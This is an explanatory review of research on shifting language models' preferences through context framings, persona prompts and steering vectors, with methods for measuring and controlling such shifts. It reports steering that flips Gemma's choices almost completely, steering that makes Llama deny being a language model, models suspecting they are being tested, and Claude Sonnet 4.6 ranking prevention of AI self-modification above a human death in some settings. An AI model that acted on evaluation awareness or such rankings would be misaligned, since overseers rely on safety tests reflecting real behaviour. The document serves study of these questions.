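# Shifting the preferences of language models with context, persona prompts and steering vectors

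## What it means to shift a model's preferences

When researchers offer a large language model two tasks and let it carry out only one, it picks some kinds of task far more often than others. These patterns are called the model's preferences, and they are regular enough to predict choices the model has not yet made. Changing the wording around a choice, telling the model to play a character, or making a small edit to its internal computation can each lead it to pick the other task, without any retraining.

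*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used a pool of tasks with Google's Gemma-3-27B. One task is a physics problem in which a moving steel ball hits a heavier object at rest. Another asks for a story about a dog and a cat who become best friends. Suppose the model, choosing between these two with no further instructions, picks the story.

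A researcher who wanted the model to choose the physics problem instead could use a context framing, which leaves both options unchanged but alters the situation around them, for instance by saying that the choice comes up while the model is writing a school essay. This may or may not be enough to change the choice. The researcher could also precede the choice with a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as a particular person or character. One persona prompt by Gilg and colleagues begins "You are a mathematician to your core." In the half of the task pool with the more precise scores, the collision problem was among Gemma's three most preferred tasks under this prompt, and the story about the dog and the cat was among its three least preferred.

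Finally, the researcher could leave the text unchanged and add a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state as it reads the physics problem, then subtract the same vector as it reads the story. Gilg and colleagues did this for 150 pairs of tasks, using a vector derived from the model's own earlier choices. The probability that Gemma picked a given task was about 0.01 when they steered against it and about 0.99 when they steered towards it. In a small pilot on a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B, the same procedure hardly changed the model's choices.

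### From text predictor to assistant

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces one token at a time by computing a probability for every token that could come next. The computation passes through a stack of layers, about sixty in Gemma-3-27B, and the numbers the model computes for each token at each layer are its activations. Each layer takes its input from a running list of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its result back to it. In Gemma-3-27B, the residual stream holds 5,376 numbers per token. Since later layers work from whatever the residual stream contains, editing it halfway through the layers affects the words the model produces.

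Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads. It can then continue almost any document, but it is not yet much of an assistant. Post-training adjusts the model on dialogues between a user and an assistant, either by showing it good responses or by rewarding them. After training, whoever deploys the model can still put standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the conversation. *On representation steering* (Wu, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt that tells a model to mention the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Gemma has no separate slot for such instructions, so Gilg and colleagues put their persona prompts at the start of the user's message.

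In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of the AI company Anthropic propose an explanation of why this training produces a recognisable character, an idea they credit to earlier writers. They argue that to predict documents well, a model has to learn during pretraining to simulate the people and characters in them. To continue a story about two colleagues who want the same job, for example, it needs some model of what each of them wants and believes. Post-training then refines one such character, the Assistant, and a person who talks to a chatbot is mostly dealing with that character. It is still an open question how complete this account is. One extreme possibility is that the underlying network has goals of its own and merely acts the part of the Assistant. The opposite possibility is that the network resembles a neutral simulation engine, and any goals belong to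 the characters. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter summary for general readers, adds that longer and more intensive post-training might make future models less persona-like.

The Assistant here is the default persona, the one a trained chatbot plays when nobody has told it to be anyone else. To check that leaving the prompt blank does not create an unusual condition, Gilg and colleagues remeasured Gemma's preferences over 200 tasks with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." The scores correlated at 0.975 with those from the run without it.

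### Three things called a preference

The word "preference" has at least three uses in this literature, and it is easy to slide between them.

A model's preferences can mean what it picks by default. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions and had each model answer the one it chose. Nearly all the models favoured questions designed to elicit the kind of text models write when free to write anything. All 20 disfavoured requests for ethical judgments and for product recommendations. Wang and colleagues call these revealed preferences because the model has to answer the question it picks, not just say which one it would like.

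A model's preferences can also mean the choices it makes when prompted to play a persona, which may be very different from its default choices. One persona that Gilg and colleagues tested is a sadist named Damien Kross. Across 6,000 tasks, the preferences Gemma showed in this role correlated at about −0.15 with its default ones, so Kross tended slightly to disfavour the tasks that the default Assistant favoured.

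"Preference" can also mean what a user wants from the model. Developers collect people's judgments about which of two responses is better, train on them, and call them preference data. But a model can learn to satisfy a user's liking for short answers without that telling us much about which tasks the model itself would take. Experiments on shifting a model's preferences are about the choices it makes by default and in a persona. In these experiments, what users want matters mainly as a possible target for the shift.

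A model's default preference is what it picks in one particular setting, the bare question, which happens to be the one researchers have used most. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same pairwise choices both as bare questions and in the middle of various writing jobs. The bare questions produced a distinct set of judgments, not a kind of average of those from the other settings.

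### Where each method acts, and what access it needs

A context framing changes the text around the choice. Trhlik and colleagues added one line above the options that named the task, such as a news article or a Reddit post, and one line below them that instructed the model to reason within that task before choosing A or B. Neither line assigned the model an identity. A persona prompt is also only text, but it changes the identity the model plays, and any change in the model's choices is supposed to follow from that.

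The border between the two is not sharp. One of the jobs in Trhlik and colleagues' experiment was a script for a vlog (a video diary). Such a script has to be written in the first person, as the user who will deliver it, which is already some way towards a persona.

Both methods only require sending the model a prompt, so they work just as well on closed models, which a company runs on its own servers without releasing the parameters. Trhlik and colleagues tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is closed.

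A steering vector acts on the computation itself. In Wu's notation, if *h* is the list of activations at some layer, the intervention replaces it with

*h* + *α* · *w*

where *w* is the steering vector and *α*, the steering strength, sets how hard to push. Doing this requires access to the model's internals. Companies have that access to their own closed models, and Gilg and colleagues cite work in which Anthropic's researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 along directions for emotion concepts. Almost everyone else has to use open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and most published tests of steering do. The evidence on steering thus comes largely from smaller and older models than the ones most people talk to, which is worth bearing in mind in any comparison with prompts.

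Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) give an example in *The Assistant Axis* of how differently a prompt and a vector can work. They told Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to play various roles and then asked it about itself. With only a persona prompt, the model answered that it was a large language model but also an engineer, so the prompt had added the role to the default persona without replacing it. When they also steered the activations away from the region associated with the Assistant, the model denied being a language model.

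### Why it matters whether preferences move

The most practical reason to study preference shifts is to predict how a model will behave. Wang and colleagues point out that a deployed model might nudge conversations towards the tasks it prefers, or put less work into the ones it does not. Measuring its preferences beforehand is of little use for predicting this if they change with the setting, and they sometimes change a great deal. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) reports on tests of 82 models on a voting dilemma between individual and group interest, using two logically equivalent wordings. The models chose a particular option 4.3% of the time under one wording and 68.8% of the time under the other. Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a guarantee from safety testing under one framing gives limited assurance under another.

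Other people want a model's preferences to shift. Social scientists and market researchers have models fill in questionnaires as a voter or customer of a given description, which is useful only if the persona's choices resemble those of the people it represents. For them, any trace of the model's default persona is a source of error. Developers with users in many countries may want one assistant to weigh family duty against personal freedom differently for different people, and a prompt or a vector costs far less than a separate model for each group. But the method has to change the preferences the user wants changed, and preferably no others.

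If an AI system has interests that count morally, satisfying its preferences may be good for its welfare. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did in a virtual environment and when choosing topics of conversation. The two correlated reliably, which they took to suggest that preference satisfaction could in principle serve as a measurable proxy for welfare. But the correlation was much stronger in some models and conditions than in others, and the models' responses changed when the test changed slightly. They remain uncertain whether they measured welfare at all.

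Because a model's preferences can be shifted, it is also unclear whether any welfare would belong to the model or to its personas. Gilg and colleagues suggest that a subject of welfare needs broadly consistent preferences. The same model can adopt an assistant persona in one conversation and a sadistic one in the next, so they think personas are more likely than models to be subjects of welfare. They add that their experiments do not test for consciousness or welfare.

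### Whether these are preferences in the human sense

Everyone in this debate can accept that models choose in regular ways. The disagreement is over whether the regularity amounts to wanting anything.

Some philosophers hold that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about, given what one believes. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies this view to language agents, programs that give a language model a memory and a way of planning. The initial description of one such agent, a character in a simulated community, gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent then held a long series of conversations that have little in common except as attempts to make the party happen. On a dispositional view, this behavior is much of what it takes to have a desire. Wang and colleagues adopt a more minimal version of the view, defining a preference as a disposition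 to choose one thing over another. This lets them leave aside whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure.

Murray Shanahan's *Talking about Large Language Models* warns against describing language models in human terms. Shanahan writes that conversation with them can create the illusion of a thinking creature, when they are fundamentally unlike us.

Experiments also give reason for doubt. People tend to work harder for outcomes they care about, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models do the same. They first had each model choose between outcomes such as policies enacted or lives saved. The choices were coherent, in that a ranking fitted to some of them predicted 94% of the rest. The researchers then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition, in which a sponsor would fund a stated outcome if the model's entry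 won. Entries written for an outcome the model ranked high beat entries written for one it ranked low 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try harder produced the better entry 76.8% of the time.

Insensitive judges probably don't explain this result, since they picked up the effect of the plain instruction. The models also didn't ignore the sponsor, because the quality of their entries fell when the prize was something generically harmful. But a motive might show in things other than writing quality. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences were consistent with the advice they gave about donations and with what they refused to do.

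Others hold intermediate positions. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein treat having beliefs and desires as a matter of internal representations and dispositions to act, and leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2026), the philosopher David Chalmers attributes "quasi-desires" to a virtual entity tied to a particular conversation, not to the model in the abstract.

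An experiment by Marks and colleagues makes it harder to attribute preferences to the character alone. They wrote a user message that promised Claude Sonnet 4.5 one task if a coin came up heads and another if it came up tails, stopped just before the result, and had the model continue the user's text. When heads meant a probability exercise and tails meant helping to poison a city's water, the model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The tilt towards the preferred task held across 50 variants, while the pretrained model from which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was made gave the two outcomes roughly even odds. Post-training had therefore affected text outside the Assistant's turns, but Marks and colleagues do not think such observations yet show whether the network has goals apart from those of the characters it plays.

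## Measuring a preference before and after

To show that an intervention shifted a preference, a researcher has to measure the preference before and after. A single answer is a poor measurement because a language model usually draws each token at random from the probabilities it has computed. It may pick a story in one run and a physics problem in the next even though nothing has changed. A setting called the temperature controls how random the draw is.

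### The procedure

The researcher first chooses a pool of options, which may be tasks to carry out, events in the world or people to save. Every score is relative to this pool. Gilg and colleagues tested how much the pool matters by dropping each of their five sources of tasks in turn and fitting the scores again. The new scores of the remaining tasks correlated with the old ones at between 0.93 and 0.99, so the pool had a modest effect.

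The researcher then shows the model the options two at a time. Each pair appears in both orders, because many models are biased towards the first or second position. The researcher repeats every question, often about ten times, and counts each option's wins. A statistical model turns the counts into a utility score for each option. After the intervention, the researcher asks the same questions again, with the same wording, orders and number of repeats, and fits a second set of scores.

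The number of questions grows roughly with the square of the number of outcomes. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs, and Trhlik and colleagues needed 122,500 answers from each model to ask about each pair ten times in each order, in each of five settings. Five hundred outcomes would take about 2.5 million answers per setting, so larger studies ask about only some of the pairs and use the fitted scores to predict the rest.

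### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a number *u* and sets the probability that A wins to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The formula can also be turned round:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = uA − uB

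The left-hand side is the log-odds of choosing A, so in this model a gap between two utility scores simply is a log-odds.

Predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. This can mislead a researcher who compares scores from before and after an intervention. If the researcher centres each set of scores on its own average, and the intervention makes one outcome much less attractive, all the other outcomes will appear to have risen a little. Trhlik and colleagues avoided this by including an outcome called "no change" and fixing its score at zero in every setting.

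Thurstone's model is older. It dates from 1927 and Bradley and Terry's from 1952, according to *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), which applied the approach to models' views on educational theory. Thurstone assumed that an option's utility varies from one occasion to the next. Each time the question comes up, both options draw a value from their own bell curve, with mean μ and spread σ, and the higher value wins. This gives

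P(A over B) = Φ((μA − μB) / √(σA² + σB²))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x.

If every option has the same spread, the choice between a Bradley–Terry and a Thurstone model hardly matters. The two curves nearly coincide once their scales match, and the rankings will usually agree. The curves diverge in the tails. At a gap where Bradley–Terry predicts about 6 wins in 1,000 for the weaker option, a matching Thurstone model predicts between 1 and 2.

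The choice between Thurstone and Bradley–Terry matters more when some options draw more erratic answers than others. If two options' means lie one unit apart, the option with the higher mean wins 84% of the time when the square root in the formula equals 1, but only 69% of the time when it equals 2. Bradley–Terry has no separate noise term for each option, so it can fit the 69% only by moving the scores closer together, which may spoil its predictions for other pairs. For the same reason, a Thurstone gap is not a log-odds, so a researcher who wants to compare results from the two models should first convert both into probabilities.

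### *Utility Engineering* and the studies that followed

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) presented the method that later studies adopted and tested. They wrote 500 short outcomes, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and asked models which of two outcomes they would prefer. They tested 18 open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For most experiments they asked each question ten times at a temperature of 1.0. They fitted Thurstone's model to the answers, with a separate mean and spread for every outcome, and used the results so far to choose new pairs, favouring outcomes with similar scores and few comparisons. Because the models only had to name an outcome, and their choices did not bring it about, Mazeika and colleagues describe their main method as eliciting stated rather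 than revealed preferences.

The choices were surprisingly coherent, and more so in larger models. One sign of incoherence is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three random outcomes was below 1%. Larger models were also more decisive, and the fitted utilities predicted their choices on unseen pairs more accurately.

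Mazeika and colleagues then tested whether superficial changes to the prompt affected the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions from English into six other languages, added typing errors and odd capitalisation, reworded the question, and replaced the labels A and B with others such as Red and Blue. They also placed the question after long software-engineering logs. The scores correlated strongly across all these variations. Changing the temperature barely affected the average utilities, with correlations above 0.99, while the number of repeats mattered somewhat more for GPT-4o.

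These checks show that the scores are not just a result of the phrasing. But a software log only adds unrelated text and doesn't change the model's task, so the scores might still change when the task does. When Trhlik and colleagues reused the method inside various writing tasks, the broad order of outcomes held but many finer rankings changed.

The basic finding that models have coherent preferences has held up on newer models. Zhou and Ackerman fitted 28 rankings, one for each combination of model and kind of outcome, and even the least accurate predicted 89% of the choices left out of the fitting.

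Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, applied a stricter test to seven open-weight models. The models compared 50 items of each of four kinds, judging which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model's answers came from a single ranking with equal noise on every item, and it usually chose A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C at least as often as it made the more lopsided of those two choices. The models broke this rule more often than chance allows, even when the researchers looked only at answers to one wording of the question with the items in one order. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favored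 sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

The rule assumes that the noise is equal for every option. Thurstone's model can violate the rule if each option has its own spread, so a failed test does not by itself rule out the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. But no choice of spreads can produce a genuine cycle like the one with the athlete.

The two findings probably conflict less than they seem. It is easier to rank a kayak against an asteroid impact than to rank fifty people in the same traffic dilemma, and a statistical test can detect departures from a consistent ranking that barely reduce the accuracy of predictions. Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several orderings, each consistent in itself, and that cycles appear when the answers are pooled. This explanation fitted many of their cases well, though not all. For Gemma 4 31B, a single ordering was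 enough on every task except the jokes. Where the explanation holds, a shift in the average scores could mean that the intervention changed what the model ranks highly, or only that it made the model use one of its existing orderings more often.

Models' preference judgments can also be inconsistent when they give numbers instead of choices. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied six models' numerical judgments about a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for something. In examples with flights, apartments and hotels, no single utility function could reproduce the answers. Because these judgments were about somebody else's preferences, they are only indirect evidence about the models' own.

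### Why percentage points mislead

The same push changes the percentage of times a model chooses an option by a lot when the model is undecided and by very little when it is nearly certain. Subtracting the percentage before the push from the percentage after is the obvious way to report a shift, but the result depends on the starting point as well as the push. The invented example below applies a log-odds shift of 0.85 to choices with different starting points.

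| Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11% | 6 |
| 30% | 50% | 20 |
| 50% | 70% | 20 |
| 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 98% | 3 |

In the Bradley–Terry model, the intervention widened the gap between the two utility scores by the same amount for choices that started at 30% and those that started at 95%. Someone who looked only at the last column might conclude that it works well on the former and fails on the latter. A small change in percentage points can also be important in practice. Going from 95% to 98% cuts the rarer choice from 5% to 2%, which matters a great deal if that choice is to help with something dangerous.

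For these reasons, the log-odds shift makes a better effect size. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) uses it to measure steerability. There is also a theoretical reason to prefer it for steering vectors. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) shows that if a model represents concepts as roughly independent directions in its activations, each extra unit of steering strength adds a constant amount to the log-odds. The same steering would trace an S-shaped curve in percentages, steep in the middle and flat at both ends.

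Log-odds become infinite at 0% and 100%, so Blandfort and colleagues add half an answer to each side of the count before computing them. This correction keeps the log-odds finite but can't make them precise. If a model picks an option in 19 of 20 trials before an intervention and 20 of 20 after it, the corrected log-odds rise by about 1.15. Going from 10 to 11 out of 20 raises them by only 0.19. One answer therefore shifts the log-odds about six times as much near 100% as near 50%, and a large shift near 100% may come from very few answers. Reporting the raw percentages and the number of trials alongside the shift lets readers see when this is the case.

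### What else moves the numbers

The answer format can change the scores even without an intervention. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks, two at a time, from a set of twelve. Five were the tasks Claude Opus 4 had liked most in Anthropic's tests, such as designing a whimsical deep-sea creature, and five were those it had liked least, such as writing a guide to making a deadly opioid. The other two were to do nothing and to do anything the model liked. The models answered either in free text, which another model read to identify the choice, or in structured output, which forced them to name one of the two options.

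With "do nothing" fixed at zero, the rating of each task had the same sign in both formats and for both models. The magnitudes often differed, and for some tasks the confidence intervals from the two formats did not overlap, so sampling noise is an unlikely explanation. The difference may arise because free text lets a model reason before it settles on an answer, but the experiment did not test this. Two studies that use different formats can thus agree on what a model likes and dislikes, but it would be risky to compare the strength of those preferences between them. Within one study, the format needs to stay the same before and after the intervention.

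Refusals explain part of the difference. In free text, both models often declined to choose between two tasks they disliked, so there were few comparisons at the bottom of the ranking and the ratings there were very uncertain. Forcing an answer supplies the missing comparisons, but the model may then pick at random. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by adding a term to Bradley–Terry. With probability α the model picks at random, with equal odds for each option, and otherwise it chooses according to the scores. If α is 0.4, an option that would otherwise win 90% of the time wins only 74%. An intervention that only made a model evasive could therefore look like one that weakened its preferences.

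Refusals bias the measurement more when the intervention affects how often they occur. Blandfort and colleagues asked models which of two groups of people to save, and sometimes added that the user would be really happy if the model favoured men. When the men were also the larger group, Llama 3.3 70B gave no valid answer in up to 51% of trials. Men were most likely to be chosen in those trials, so discarding them makes the model look less willing to favour men than it may be. The researchers kept these cases because they regard the refusals as a kind of resistance. That seems reasonable as long as the refusal rate appears next to the choice rate for every condition.

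Position bias can be just as large. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines 27 runs in which language models chose between two texts, one of them written by a model. In the median run, the order of the texts determined the choice on 40% of the items. GPT-3.5 chose the second text nine times in ten in one run, and Llama 3.1 70B chose the first 92% of the time in another.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret picking the same letter in both orders as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't offer that option. GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders when the choice was between $3,000 and a car. Raising the sum to $10,000 made it choose the money in both orders, and lowering it to $1,000 made it choose the car. Counting "always A" as a 50–50 split also improved the fit of their utility models.

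Averaging over the two orders keeps position bias from favouring one option, but the average can still understate an intervention's effect. For example, suppose a model picks the first of two equally good options 95% of the time. If an intervention raises the utility of one option by 1, that option's average share rises from 50% to only about 55%, compared with 73% for a model without position bias. A weak result may therefore reflect strong position bias rather than a weak intervention, and reporting the two orders separately helps distinguish the two.

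Models may also notice that they are being tested. Asked to choose between writing Holocaust denial and planning to indoctrinate schoolchildren, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined both and added that the requests seemed designed to test it. DeepSeek V3.2 reasoned similarly when Blandfort and colleagues added a vague remark about what people tend to prefer: "Maybe it's a test of whether you are influenced by such suggestions." It is unclear how often such suspicions change the choice. Their effects would cancel out if they were equally common before and after the intervention, but in DeepSeek's case the intervention itself aroused the suspicion. A cue that fails in a bare test question might work better in an ordinary conversation, where it would be less conspicuous.

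### Controls for a claim of steerability

To show that an intervention shifts a model's preferences, researchers need to know how much its choices vary without it. Trhlik and colleagues measured this on Llama 3.3 70B by testing whether its rankings of countries changed when they reworded the instructions or, separately, varied the temperature. Rewording produced a significant difference in 3 of 30 comparisons, and varying the temperature did so in 8 of 150. The temperature result is about 5%, the rate expected by chance at the usual significance threshold. Changing the writing job produced a difference in 37% of comparisons, well above both baselines. An easier check is to run the original questions again. When Blandfort and colleagues did this, the average choice rate shifted by 1 to 2.5 percentage points, depending on the test.

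Researchers should also run the intervention in the opposite direction. A sentence in favour of option A may change the answers because it favours A, or because it makes the prompt longer, more emotional or more suspicious. If a matching sentence in favour of B moves the choices the same way, then favouring A does not explain the first result. Blandfort and colleagues built their design around such pairs. The equivalent test for a steering vector is to subtract it and see whether the preference reverses.

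Even a reversal doesn't show that the particular vector matters, because a large enough change to a model's activations can alter its output whatever the direction of the change. Adding a random vector of the same length tests for this. When Gilg and colleagues tried it on Gemma-3-27B, the random vector had no effect. For prompts, a comparable control is an irrelevant sentence with similar grammar.

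The researcher should test the intervention on options that played no part in designing it. Otherwise a vector may work only on the tasks used to build it, and a prompt may have done best among dozens of attempts only by chance. Gilg and colleagues fitted their vector on 4,000 tasks, used another 1,000 to adjust the fitting, and drew the steering pairs from a further 1,000. Complete separation is hard even with this much care. They picked the layer to steer using 50 pairs from that last group, and 38 of the 150 pairs in the main steering test contained a task from those 50. They also chose the range of steering strengths to display after seeing the results. The effect was so large that neither problem is likely to overturn it, but either could make a weaker effect look stronger than it is.

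Researchers need to check that a steered model is still coherent, because a broken model can appear to have changed its preference. Suppose a model picks an option 5% of the time, and strong steering scrambles it so badly that it answers A or B at random. It then picks the option 50% of the time, an apparent gain of 45 percentage points. A one-letter answer doesn't reveal the problem, so researchers also have to ask the steered model for longer text. When Gilg and colleagues steered Gemma on open-ended requests, a judge model rated at most 4% of the responses incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, measured as a fraction of the average size of the activations. It rated 11% incoherent at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10.

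## Changing the context around a choice

Two preference shifts of the same size can mean different things, because some context framings change what the model is choosing between while others keep the stakes of the choice exactly the same.

### What a framing adds to the prompt

In a question with no added context, of the kind Blandfort and colleagues used, the model reads that it can save either five young people or six old people from death and must answer A or B.

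A task framing presents this choice as a step in a larger job. Trhlik and colleagues named the job before the question and referred to it again afterward, because an instruction can have less influence when other text separates it from the answer. An asker framing adds a sentence about who is asking, such as "We are on the Anthropic model welfare team." A stated user preference also adds one sentence, "I personally would prefer to save" followed by the name of one group.

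Emotional and relational details go inside the scenario. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) gives the example of a gang whose hostages can be rescued only if someone kills its leader. The relational version replaces the hostages with "your family". Emotional versions add vivid details of the suffering, such as terrified screams.

Rewording a gain as a loss adds no information. A treatment that saves 200 of 600 patients also lets 400 die, so a consistent chooser should answer both versions the same way. Models often give different answers when the wording changes but the logic doesn't, as the voting dilemma with 82 models showed. Sauter and Schirmer's third kind of variation, which they call consequentialist, is close to this kind of rewording. It states the harm that breaking a rule would prevent, for instance by adding "to prevent greater loss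 of life". But that phrase also gives a reason to choose one of the options, which a pure change from gains to losses would not.

A model can become more willing to kill the gang's leader when the hostages are family without contradicting itself, because the option now includes a family member's life and many people think they owe more to their families than to strangers. It is harder to justify a model valuing lives differently because the question appears in a Reddit post.

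### The same choices in five settings

Trhlik and colleagues collected more than 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models made each choice while writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a vlog script, and also in answer to a bare question, which the researchers call the neutral context. A model could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing A or B. The main patterns also appeared when the models had to answer with a single token, which suggests that they don't depend on the written reasoning.

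In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people. The other two asked which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy. For every question and every pair of settings, the researchers tested whether the countries' win rates differed between the two settings. On Llama 3.3 70B, 22 of 60 tests (37%) found a significant difference, well above the rates for paraphrases and temperature changes.

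The rate across all five models was also 37%. It was 40% for the matters of taste and 31% for the two factual questions. Life expectancy in Peru does not depend on whether somebody is writing a vlog, so a changed answer there is a change in what the model reports as fact rather than a new preference. Some of the changed answers to the other questions may have the same cause.

An earlier audit of GPT-4o-mini by Kerche and colleagues concluded from about 20 million comparisons that the model favours the Global North. Trhlik and colleagues found that this kind of bias depends on the setting. Relative to its own average, each of the five models leaned towards the Global South when writing a vlog and towards the Global North when answering the bare question. Random noise is unlikely to have moved five models from three countries the same way. The gap between the average ranks of the Global North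 and Global South moved by 1.9 places out of 15 on matters of taste and by 0.4 on factual questions.

The second experiment used 50 outcomes like those Mazeika and colleagues studied, in six domains: human lives, money, animals, power for AI systems, the model's own fate, and world events such as a nuclear war. Here the order of preference stayed broadly the same across settings. The rank correlation between pairs of settings, which is 1 when the orders are identical, averaged 0.96.

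A correlation that high is easy to reach when the outcomes range from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, because almost any setting will rank those extremes far apart, and the extremes largely determine the correlation. The rankings agreed less within a single domain. For outcomes about human life, the rankings from the two most different settings correlated at 0.59 on Llama 3.3 70B and at only 0.42 on Qwen3. World events were the most stable domain. Across all pairs of settings, an outcome's rank differed significantly in 21.9% of comparisons. About 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly in at least one of the ten pairs, a higher percentage because each outcome was compared ten times.

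| Model | Country tests with a significant difference | Outcome ranks that differed significantly | Median change in exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15 of 60 | 12.0% | 1.69-fold |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 22 of 60 | 17.4% | 2.15-fold |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 of 60 | 17.6% | 2.49-fold |
| Qwen3 30B | 21 of 60 | 29.4% | 2.33-fold |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 of 60 | 33.0% | 3.68-fold |

The smallest model was the steadiest on all three measures, and Claude was the least steady. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to context grows with capability. Five models from four families are weak evidence of a trend, but they give no reason to expect stronger models to be less sensitive.

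### Exchange rates

The last column of the table concerns the exchange rate between outcomes, or how much one is worth to a model in units of another. Trhlik and colleagues computed it by dividing one outcome's utility score by the other's, with "no change" fixed at zero. Suppose preventing a death scores 3 in two settings, while receiving a million dollars scores 1.5 in the first and 0.75 in the second. Preventing the death is then worth twice as much as the money in the first setting and four times as much in the second. The order of the two outcomes is the same in both settings, but the exchange rate doubles.

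Mazeika and colleagues reported exchange rates, such as how many lives in one country a model would trade for one in another, as stable properties of a model. For each pair of outcomes, Trhlik and colleagues divided the largest exchange rate across the five settings by the smallest. The median ratio, averaged over the models, was 2.47. For exchanges between money and human lives, the median ratio was 1.89, so the price a model puts on a life can nearly double when the writing job changes.

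These figures probably overstate the instability somewhat, because the largest of five noisy estimates always exceeds the smallest, even if nothing real has changed. When the researchers compared the settings two at a time, the typical change was 1.55-fold. Ratios also become erratic when the lower number is close to zero, which may explain why the most unstable 5% of pairs changed more than 38-fold. A utility score comes from how dependably a model picks an outcome, which may not be the same as how much the model values it. The finding is mainly a problem for anyone who wants to quote a single exchange rate as a fact about a model.

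Some of the reversals concern outcomes that safety researchers care about. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the vlog and for none in the other three settings. A safety test that used only the bare question would not have found this ranking for any region.

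### Why the neutral prompt is a context too

Answers to the neutral prompt, which asks the bare question, lay near one edge of the range across settings. In the utility experiment, the neutral prompt produced the second-largest rank shifts, after Reddit. In the country experiment, it gave the most northern-leaning answers relative to each model's average. These results are evidence against treating the bare question as the model's true preference and the other settings as distortions of it. If that view were right, the neutral answers should lie somewhere in the middle, with each setting shifting them in a different direction.

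The models' written reasoning also supports this. Under the neutral prompt, they wrote in a formal style close to that of a school essay and hedged more than in any other setting. They didn't give their verdict until the last third of the text, compared with about the midpoint in the news article. A model given two options and no explanation still has to write some kind of text, and it seems to default to the kind that usually follows such a question.

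The bare question is still useful as a shared reference point, but it is also a context. An experimenter could just as well take the answers given with the Reddit post as the baseline and measure the effect of removing the post.

### Pushing in both directions

Unlike a writing job, a stated user preference favours one option, so it allows a more informative experiment. Blandfort and colleagues measured each choice without any influence, then with a sentence in favour of option A, then with the same sentence in favour of option B. They tested DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 235B, each with and without reasoning.

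They used three sets of questions. The first was the rescue dilemma, with groups of one to ten people who differed in gender, age, wealth, nationality or handedness. The second was BBQ, a benchmark of questions that invite stereotyped answers, with the "unknown" option removed. The third was DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral conflicts, where the added sentence favoured a value behind one of the options instead of a group of people.

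The study used seven kinds of push. The prompt could contain the user's preference, an emotional appeal, a survey result, a vague rumour about what people prefer, or the claim that a helpful and thoughtful assistant would favour one group. It could also contain three worked examples in which the smaller group was always saved, or tell the model that it was a member of one of the groups, which is really a persona prompt. On average, a push moved the choice rate by 15.0 percentage points in the rescue dilemma, 17.7 on BBQ and 12.3 on DailyDilemmas. These shifts are far larger than the drift from asking the questions again.

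Some effects are much larger than the averages. On one group of BBQ questions about age, DeepSeek without reasoning chose a given answer 47% of the time. The sentence about what a thoughtful assistant would favour raised that to 95% in one direction and lowered it to 2% in the other, shifts of about 3.1 and 3.8 in log-odds.

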